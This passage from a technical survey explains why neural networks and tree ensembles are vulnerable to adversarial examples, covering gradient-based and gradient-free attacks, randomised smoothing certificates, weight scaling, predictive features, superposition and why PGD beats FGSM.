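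The successful attack averaged the gradients at 20,000 random points around the current input, using noise with a standard deviation of 8/255. It took 100 steps, or about two million gradients per image. This averaging ignores the jumps in the function, because a random point almost never lands exactly on one. Since the attack worked, the pieces between the jumps must have sloped in a consistent enough direction on average. The network apparently kept a roughly linear trend over the distance that mattered to the attacker.

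Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the jumps could also create adversarial examples, even where an ordinary network would have been confidently correct. Combining k-WTA with adversarial training was worse than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak to prepare the network for a stronger one.

k-WTA was one of thirteen published defences that they examined, and they substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Nearly all of the original papers had already tested attacks tailored to their defences.

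### Trees have no slope to follow

An ensemble of decision trees has a flat output between jumps, whereas a k-WTA network's output still slopes there. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a particular pixel is brighter than 0.5, and each chain ends in a fixed number. The model adds these numbers across all its trees to get a score. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the thresholds, where it is undefined, so averaging gradients gives zero too.

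Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, found adversarial examples for tree ensembles without gradients. They wrote the search as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. One set of variables represents the result of each threshold test, and another represents where each tree's chain of tests ends. The constraints keep the two sets consistent and require a wrong label. A solver then finds the smallest change to the image that satisfies them. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) points out that if the solver shows that the constraints have no solution, no adversarial example exists.

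Kantchelian and colleagues trained several kinds of model to distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s and searched for the smallest change to each of 100 test images that would fool each model. The tree ensembles were among the most accurate models, with error rates of 0.20% and 0.25%, but they were the easiest to fool under all four norms tested. The researchers contrast this result with the linear explanation, because boosted trees are extremely nonlinear yet seemed even more fragile than neural networks.

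The comparison with the deep network is less reliable than it sounds, because the attack on it used gradient descent, which may miss the smallest change and so make the network look more robust than it is. The comparison with linear classifiers and a shallow piecewise linear network is firmer, because the smallest changes for those models were computed exactly. Still, the tree results prove that a model can have adversarial examples without being locally linear in any useful sense, though they don't show that networks and trees are vulnerable for the same reason.

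One likely reason trees have adversarial examples is that a pixel's value can lie extremely close to a threshold. Crossing the threshold changes the score by a fixed amount, however short the step. Many trees can also test the same pixel, so small changes in the score can add up, as they do in a linear model.

Finding an adversarial example can take much longer without a gradient. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the search is NP-hard for tree ensembles, so no known method is fast in every case. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles* reports that the exact solver can take up to an hour to find one adversarial example. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) describes a quicker heuristic search through combinations of the trees' leaves.

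Adversarial examples also transfer between trees. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) compares many accurate decision trees for the same task. Trees whose predictions resemble those of the attacked tree tend to be more vulnerable to the same adversarial examples. Shared gradients can't explain this, so transfer alone isn't evidence for the linear explanation.

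The choice of attack matters even more for trees than for networks. Rajhans and Khawarev tested XGBoost, a widely used program for building tree ensembles, on phishing-link and network-intrusion data. They used two attacks: ZOO, which estimates each slope by changing one feature slightly and comparing the losses, and Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss. The table gives accuracy averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature.

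| Data | No attack | ZOO | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing links | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 |
| Network intrusions | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 |

ZOO had almost no effect on the phishing data, although it evaluated the model about 980 times per example at each budget, compared with 150 for Square Attack. Its small test changes rarely crossed a threshold, so the estimated slopes were zero. In a separate test, increasing the number of steps from 20 to 200 made no difference. These figures come from single runs on 300 examples. Most of the altered phishing features would be impossible in a real link, because the original features take only two or three values. This makes the attacks less of a practical threat but doesn't affect the conclusion about gradients.

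### Averaging over a neighbourhood

An attacker cares about the slope over a step of a certain length. One way to measure it is to average the model's output over random noise and differentiate the average. Let δ be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, and let E stand for the average over that noise. The smoothed function is

F(x) = E[f(x + δ)].

F is differentiable even if f is a step function. The average is a weighted sum of the values of f at all points, with weights that follow a bell curve centred on x. Moving x slides the bell curve but leaves the values of f where they are. Only the bell curve has to be differentiated, and it is perfectly smooth. The result, which *GREAT Score* (2023) gives as Stein's lemma, is

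gradient of F at x = E[δ · f(x + δ)] / σ².

The right-hand side depends only on values of f, not on its derivatives. For a function that jumps from 0 to 1, F is the probability that the noisy input lands where f is 1. F is steepest at the jump, where its slope is 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.40/σ. Leonardi and Spallanzani (2020), in *Analytical aspects of non-differentiable neural networks*, use noise in a similar way, layer by layer, to build differentiable approximations of non-differentiable networks.

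If a function f takes values between 0 and 1, its average over Gaussian noise δ with standard deviation σ in each pixel can't have a slope steeper than about 0.40/σ, however many pixels there are. Along any direction u of length 1, the slope of the average at x is E[(u·δ) f(x + δ)]/σ². Salman and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, first bound this slope by replacing f with 1 and u·δ with its absolute value, which gives √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.80/σ. But f can't be negative, so the slope is largest when f is 1 where u·δ is positive and 0 elsewhere. This halves the bound to about 0.40/σ, the value given by Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*.

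The formula without derivatives is exact, but when Salman and colleagues used it to attack smoothed classifiers, the attack was weak, probably because estimates from a limited number of samples vary too much. Averaging the network's gradients over noise samples worked better, and the attack kept improving up to about 128 samples per step. So where useful gradients exist, they greatly reduce the computation the search needs, even though they aren't needed to define the direction.

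### What randomised smoothing certifies

Randomised smoothing turns this average into a defence. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the original model chooses most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that its label can't change under any perturbation with an L2 norm below

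R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here p_A is the probability of the most common class under noise and p_B is the probability of the second most common. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. With two classes, σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.977, the certified distance is about 0.5.

The theorem assumes nothing about the original model, which could be a ReLU network, a k-WTA network or a tree ensemble. But it covers only the smoothed classifier, so the original model may still have adversarial examples. For a neural network, the probabilities have to be estimated from noisy copies of the image. Salman and colleagues used 100,000 copies, with at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate.

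On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of images at an L2 distance of 0.5, using a classifier with 67% accuracy on clean images. At a distance of 3, the best figure was 12%. These distances are short if the attacker can change every pixel. A distance of 0.5 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image changes each value by only 0.0013, about a third of one step in an 8-bit image.

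The formula also gives the largest distance that can be certified from these probabilities alone, and the worst case is a linear classifier. Smoothing a linear classifier with two classes doesn't change any of its labels, because the noise is symmetrical around the input. The certified distance is then exactly the distance to the original boundary. A change of length 0.05 that fools a linear classifier also fools its smoothed version. Averaging can remove errors caused by small-scale roughness, but not errors caused by a steep linear trend. Training has to remove those, and Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images.

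### Replacing words

An attacker can't make arbitrarily small changes to text. A text classifier usually converts each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the network processes. The network has a gradient with respect to those numbers, but the attacker can only change them by swapping one word for another. If the old word has embedding a and the new one has embedding b, the linear approximation predicts that the margin changes by g·(b − a), where g is the gradient of the margin at a.

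This prediction takes little compute, since one gradient gives an estimate for every possible replacement in the sentence. It is also rough, because the distance between two words is fixed and may be far greater than the range over which the approximation holds. The points between them don't correspond to any word, so ordinary training never runs the network on those points.

Suppose the margin along a line of embeddings is 0.5 − 2t + 1.5t², with the original word at t = 0 and two possible replacements on the same line.

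| Replacement | Position t | Predicted margin | Actual margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 0.6 | −0.70 | −0.16 |
| Second word | 1.5 | −2.50 | 0.88 |

The gradient ranks the second word as the better attack, but only the first one works. An attacker can get around this by shortlisting words with the gradient and then running the classifier on each candidate. The classifier's output on a sentence determines whether that sentence is an adversarial example, and the gradient only helps the attacker choose which sentences to try.

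*Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) applies smoothing to text and proves the 0.80/σ slope bound for the smoothed classifier. The resulting guarantee covers a distance between vectors, not a number of changed words. Suppose the noise is added to the embeddings, the certified distance is 0.5, and each replacement moves one word's embedding by 0.3. Replacing two words moves the whole input by 0.42, which the certificate covers, but replacing three moves it by 0.52, which it doesn't.

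## Why the gradient is large compared with the margin

A function can be exactly linear and have no adversarial examples if its slope is shallow. Linearity alone therefore doesn't explain why trained networks respond so steeply to changes that mean nothing to people. Researchers have proposed several reasons, and most add to the linear explanation more than they compete with it.

### The scale of the weights

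Goodfellow and colleagues estimated that an attacker's effect on a linear score grows in proportion to the number of inputs, d, if the average weight stays the same. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues pointed out that the average weight shrinks as d grows, so the effect grows only in proportion to √d.

1. To stop the attacker's effect from growing with the image, the average weight would have to shrink as fast as 1/d.
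2. Engineers choose a unit's starting weights at random, with a variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs. This keeps signals at a steady size from layer to layer, and it makes a typical weight about 1/√d.
3. The attacker's effect on a single linear unit therefore grows as √d, as in the earlier example with weights of ±1/√d.

The unit's output stays about the same size for any d, so the gradient also grows relative to the margin. Smaller starting weights would not change this ratio, because they would shrink the gradient and the output by the same factor.

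Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the √d law also holds for deep ReLU networks at the start of training, including convolutional ones. The gradient for one pixel is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the output. A wider layer adds paths, but its weights have a smaller variance, and the two effects cancel exactly. The expected square of each gradient coordinate is therefore 1/d, whatever the network's depth and width. The proof assumes that whether a unit is active doesn't depend on the weights.

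Average pooling, which replaces a block of values with their mean, is an exception. It gives each of n values a weight of 1/n, which is smaller than the usual 1/√n. In theory, a network that shrinks the image only by average pooling would have no dependence on d. On CIFAR-10, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that average pooling made trained networks more robust than the alternatives, but by less than the theory predicts. Training had made the gradients about ten times larger.

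### Larger images and copied pixels

To test the law after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. They trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size, and let the attacker change each pixel by at most 0.08% of its range. As the images grew, the L1 norm of the gradient still increased linearly with √d and the networks became more vulnerable, but their accuracy on clean images didn't change. The largest images have 64 times as many inputs as the smallest, so strict proportionality to √d would mean an eightfold increase in the norm.

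Copying pixels adds no information, so the number of dimensions can't be responsible by itself. The way the starting weights are set could also matter, as a single linear unit shows. If each pixel becomes 64 copies, the usual scaling makes each starting weight an eighth of its former size. The copies are always equal in an enlarged image, so only the sum of their 64 weights matters. This sum has the same typical size as the old weight, so the unit treats enlarged images much as it treated the originals. But an attacker can change each copy according to the sign of its own weight, which has 64 × ⅛ = 8 times the effect of changing the original pixel by the same amount.

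Ordinary gradient descent can't remove this weakness from the unit, because the weights on identical pixels get identical updates, so the differences between them never change. A penalty on large weights would remove it. This may explain why Tanay and Griffin's linear SVM, which has such a penalty, needed almost the same change per pixel at both image sizes. Convolutional networks share weights across positions, so the calculation applies to them only approximately. Still, PGD training greatly weakened the dependence on size, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues describe its effect as similar to shrinking the images back to their original size.

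Another experiment used about 80,000 ImageNet photographs at 256 × 256 pixels and shrunken versions of them, so the extra pixels in the larger images held real detail instead of copies. Vulnerability still depended on image size in much the same way, so copying isn't the whole explanation. With PGD training, the full-size photographs gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness than the shrunken ones. Extra pixels can therefore help a network if training controls how it responds to them.

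This account explains why the slope is as steep as the linear explanation requires. Across networks trained in several different ways, vulnerability was almost a function of the average gradient norm, which supports the link between the two. This result doesn't separate the effect of slope from that of curvature, since robust training usually lowers both. A more specific clue is that gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images, and the gap grew as √d. The researchers suggest that, away from the training examples, networks tend to return to the steep gradients they had at initialization.

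### Size or angle

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, attribute this fragility more to the gradient's angle than to its size. Their simplest case has d random training examples, each with d coordinates and its own class. A linear network gives the correct class a score of exactly 1 and every other class 0.

Each class score must be zero on all the other examples, so it depends only on the component in the one direction at right angles to all of them. An example has length about √d, but its component in that direction is only about 1. A change of length about 2 is typically enough to swap two classes' scores, however large d is. A classifier that picks the nearest training example would withstand any change of length up to about √(d/2), which is 274 for a photograph with 150,528 coordinates.

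For a linear score without a bias, size and angle describe the same quantity, as in the random networks described earlier. Here, however, the score is steep because of fitting the training data, not because of the starting weights. The example is extreme because d examples in d dimensions leave a linear network no choice of weights.

Gao and colleagues also point out that the nearest-example classifier, like the network, withstands random changes on the order of √d times larger than deliberate ones. This gap therefore exists even in a robust classifier, so it can't explain why networks are fragile.

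### Predictive but fragile features

The output of a network might also change steeply in some direction because that direction helps the network classify images correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still correlates after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to the image. The researchers argue that datasets contain many useful features that are not robust, and that ordinary training doesn't penalize a network for using them.

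They analysed a simple case in which the measurements in each class follow a bell curve and the best classifier is exactly linear. If the measurements are uncorrelated, the best weight for each is proportional to the difference between its two class averages, divided by its variance. Suppose one measurement averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and another averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

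| Measurements used | Accuracy | Distance from class average to boundary |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 84.1% | 1 |
| Second only | 97.7% | 0.1 |
| Both, with the best weights | 98.7% | 0.125 |

The best classifier gives the second measurement 40 times as much weight as the first. Its boundary tilts towards a direction in which the data barely vary, as in Tanay and Griffin's account. Here, though, the tilt improves accuracy on new data and does not result from overfitting.

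To find out whether real attacks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that look mislabelled. They took each training image, chose a target class, and added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network predict that class. They then relabelled the image as the target class, so a picture of a dog might have the label "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on normal, correctly labelled images.

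| Training data | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, target fixed by original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most convincing because every image there has a label that doesn't match its visible content. If all dogs are labeled "cat", a network that learns from the visible dogs will do badly on the test. The new network must have learned from the perturbations, which therefore contain patterns that also occur in real cats.

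"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports an experiment in which training images were rebuilt to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a network with considerable robustness. When the images were rebuilt using an ordinary network instead, training on them produced an accurate network with almost no robustness. This suggests that the data, as well as the training method, affects how large a network's gradient becomes.

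According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), research groups that had been sceptical replicated and extended the results in the journal *Distill*. But useful features don't account for all adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues note that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't transfer between models and that a new network can't learn anything useful from. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on random points with coin-flip labels. These networks were also easy to fool, although no feature of that data could predict a new label.

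This account doesn't cover how far the linear approximation holds, so it is compatible with the linear explanation. It differs from the weight-scaling account on where the steepness comes from, and training a new network on the perturbations can help to distinguish the two sources. The new network should learn something about real images if the steepness is due to predictive features, but nothing if it is left over from random starting weights. The evidence so far suggests that both kinds of steepness exist. The relabelling results can't come from one network's random weights, since networks with other architectures learned from the same images. Conversely, differences between copied pixels can't be predictive features, because they never occur in the enlarged images.

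### Features that share directions

Research on the internal workings of networks suggests another source of steepness. Many researchers think a network represents a feature, such as fur or wheels, as a direction in the space of its hidden activations. A layer with 20 units can have only 20 directions at right angles to one another, but it can store more features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This works well when few features are active at once, because each one only slightly activates the others. An attacker can activate many overlapping features together, so these small effects add up, much as tiny pixel changes do in the linear argument.

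*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that a small network's vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed, and that this vulnerability closely tracked the number of features stored per dimension. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained similar networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. They varied superposition by changing how often each feature appeared. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped where the features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored per dimension.

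In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used a task whose correct answer they could recompute after an attack. Each input lists evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. The network is linear, with a hidden layer smaller than the number of classes. They derived the best attack from the overlaps between class directions and compared it with the perturbations PGD found. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

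That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two attacks would nearly agree in any linear network. The derived attack is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, and PGD follows the gradient of the loss. A more informative test used a network with as many hidden dimensions as classes. This network stored the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no input that changed its answer without also changing the correct one. It was exactly as linear as the earlier network, so the harmful slopes must have come from compression.

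Stevinson and colleagues could also control how often attacks transferred between networks by changing the correlations in the data. When the evidence for different classes was independent, networks arranged their features differently and 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations forced networks into nearly identical arrangements, and 98% transferred.

The evidence from realistic networks is more limited. One study put a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers and tested whether overlaps between class directions there predicted how an attack would affect the scores of other classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had 2 dimensions but only 0.16 when it had 10. With 2 dimensions, the network classified only 58.7% of clean images correctly, compared with 89.3% with 10. Overlap between classes in the last layer therefore explains the attacks well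 under severe compression but explains little otherwise, although features in earlier layers may overlap too. Strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had a similar effect to a narrow layer.

Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet18 image networks with sparse autoencoders, which are trained to reconstruct a network's activations from a few features at a time. The autoencoders worked better on adversarially trained networks, and Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition. But the autoencoders may have worked better because robust networks use less of the image and so have less complex activations.

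Stevinson and colleagues describe their account as a refinement of the linear explanation, and that seems right. Linearity lets small effects add up, and superposition helps determine which directions have large effects. They say superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. A logistic regression has no hidden layer in which to store features, yet FGSM easily fooled one on handwritten 3s and 7s. Measuring how much superposition matters in practice would require varying it in a full-size network while keeping the data and accuracy the same, but Gorton and Lewis know of no way to control it in real models.

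### The dimension of each class

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* bases its explanation on the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with high confidence, usually a probability above 0.9. The researchers sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network was confident enough. They then calculated the samples' participation ratio, which is 1 if the samples vary in a single direction and equals the number of input dimensions if they vary equally in all directions.

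| Model | Number of inputs | Ratio for real images of a class | Ratio for the model's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 |
| CLIP, which matches images to text | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 |

CLIP's figure was just as high for a description made of random letters. The researchers argue that a set that fills so much of the space must come close to every image. Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones had lower ratios, down to about 250, and their class sets were further from random starting images.

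Even if the correlation is real, the high ratio could result from steep gradients rather than cause vulnerability. The random starting images vary equally in every direction. If the gradient is steep, a short move makes the network confident, so the samples keep almost all of that variation and the ratio stays high. The set of images above the confidence threshold has full dimension in any network with continuous outputs, because every image strictly above the threshold is surrounded by a small ball of images that are also above it.

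A class can also extend in every dimension and still be far from real images. In Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white problem, both classes have all 10,000 dimensions, yet the boundary is far from every image. In the researchers' own toy model, which treats a class as an ellipsoid, the squared distance from a random image to the class is about 50 even with all 3,072 dimensions, so the distance is about 7. An attack limited to 8/255 per pixel can move a CIFAR-10 image by at most 1.7.

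This account is compatible with the linear one, although the researchers present it as an alternative, because a steep linear classifier also has classes that extend in every dimension. None of the 18 networks was trained to lower the ratio. A direct test would do this and track the networks' slopes and margins. If robustness improved without any change in the curvature or in the slope relative to the margin, dimension would affect robustness independently of both.

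### Why many steps beat one

The same researchers object that the linear theory does not easily explain why PGD beats FGSM. This objection is weaker with three or more classes, because PGD can then beat FGSM even if every class score is exactly linear. Both attacks usually follow the gradient of the loss, which is a weighted sum of the directions towards all the wrong classes, with more weight on classes with higher scores. These weights change as the attack changes the input. PGD recomputes them at each step, but FGSM uses only the initial ones.

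Suppose the attacker can change each of two inputs by up to 1, and the changes are a and b. Two wrong classes start behind the correct one, and their leads over it are

- class A: −3.2 + 4a + b
- class B: −2.5 + a − b

| Attack | Change (a, b) | Lead of A | Lead of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | −3.2 | −2.5 |
| FGSM | (1, −1) | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| PGD, three steps of 0.25 | (0.75, −0.75) | −0.95 | −1.0 |
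| PGD, four steps of 0.25 | (1, −0.5) | 0.3 | −1.0 |

Class B is ahead of A at the start, so both attacks begin by lowering b. After three steps, A has overtaken B, and PGD succeeds by reversing the change to b, which FGSM can't do. PGD's advantage therefore doesn't prove that the scores are nonlinear, although the margin in this example has a kink where the leading wrong class changes.

Measurements on trained networks leave the same ambiguity. On test images enlarged to 256 pixels per side, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the loss gradient at the original image was only about half as large as the average gradient on the way to the adversarial example. Strong curvature in the network could explain this gap, but so could the loss function alone. If a two-class margin falls in a straight line from 1 to −1, the loss gradient at the start is 54% of the average. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues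 also compared one-step and many-step attacks on ten networks. The attacks' success rates differed considerably, but each rose almost linearly with the average gradient norm.

Gorton and Lewis found a larger difference inside ResNet18. In its last stage, the autoencoder detected an average of 126 active features for clean images, 128 after FGSM and 351 after PGD. They suggest that many-step attacks exploit interference that builds up over the layers. Such a buildup would be a departure from linearity, but the number of active features doesn't show how much the interference contributes to the errors.

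The account based on dimension doesn't explain PGD's advantage either, since an error can be close without one step finding it. A cleaner comparison would have both attacks maximize the same quantity, the score of one chosen wrong class minus the score of the correct class. If the scores were exactly linear, PGD would then have no advantage, so any remaining gap would come from nonlinearity.
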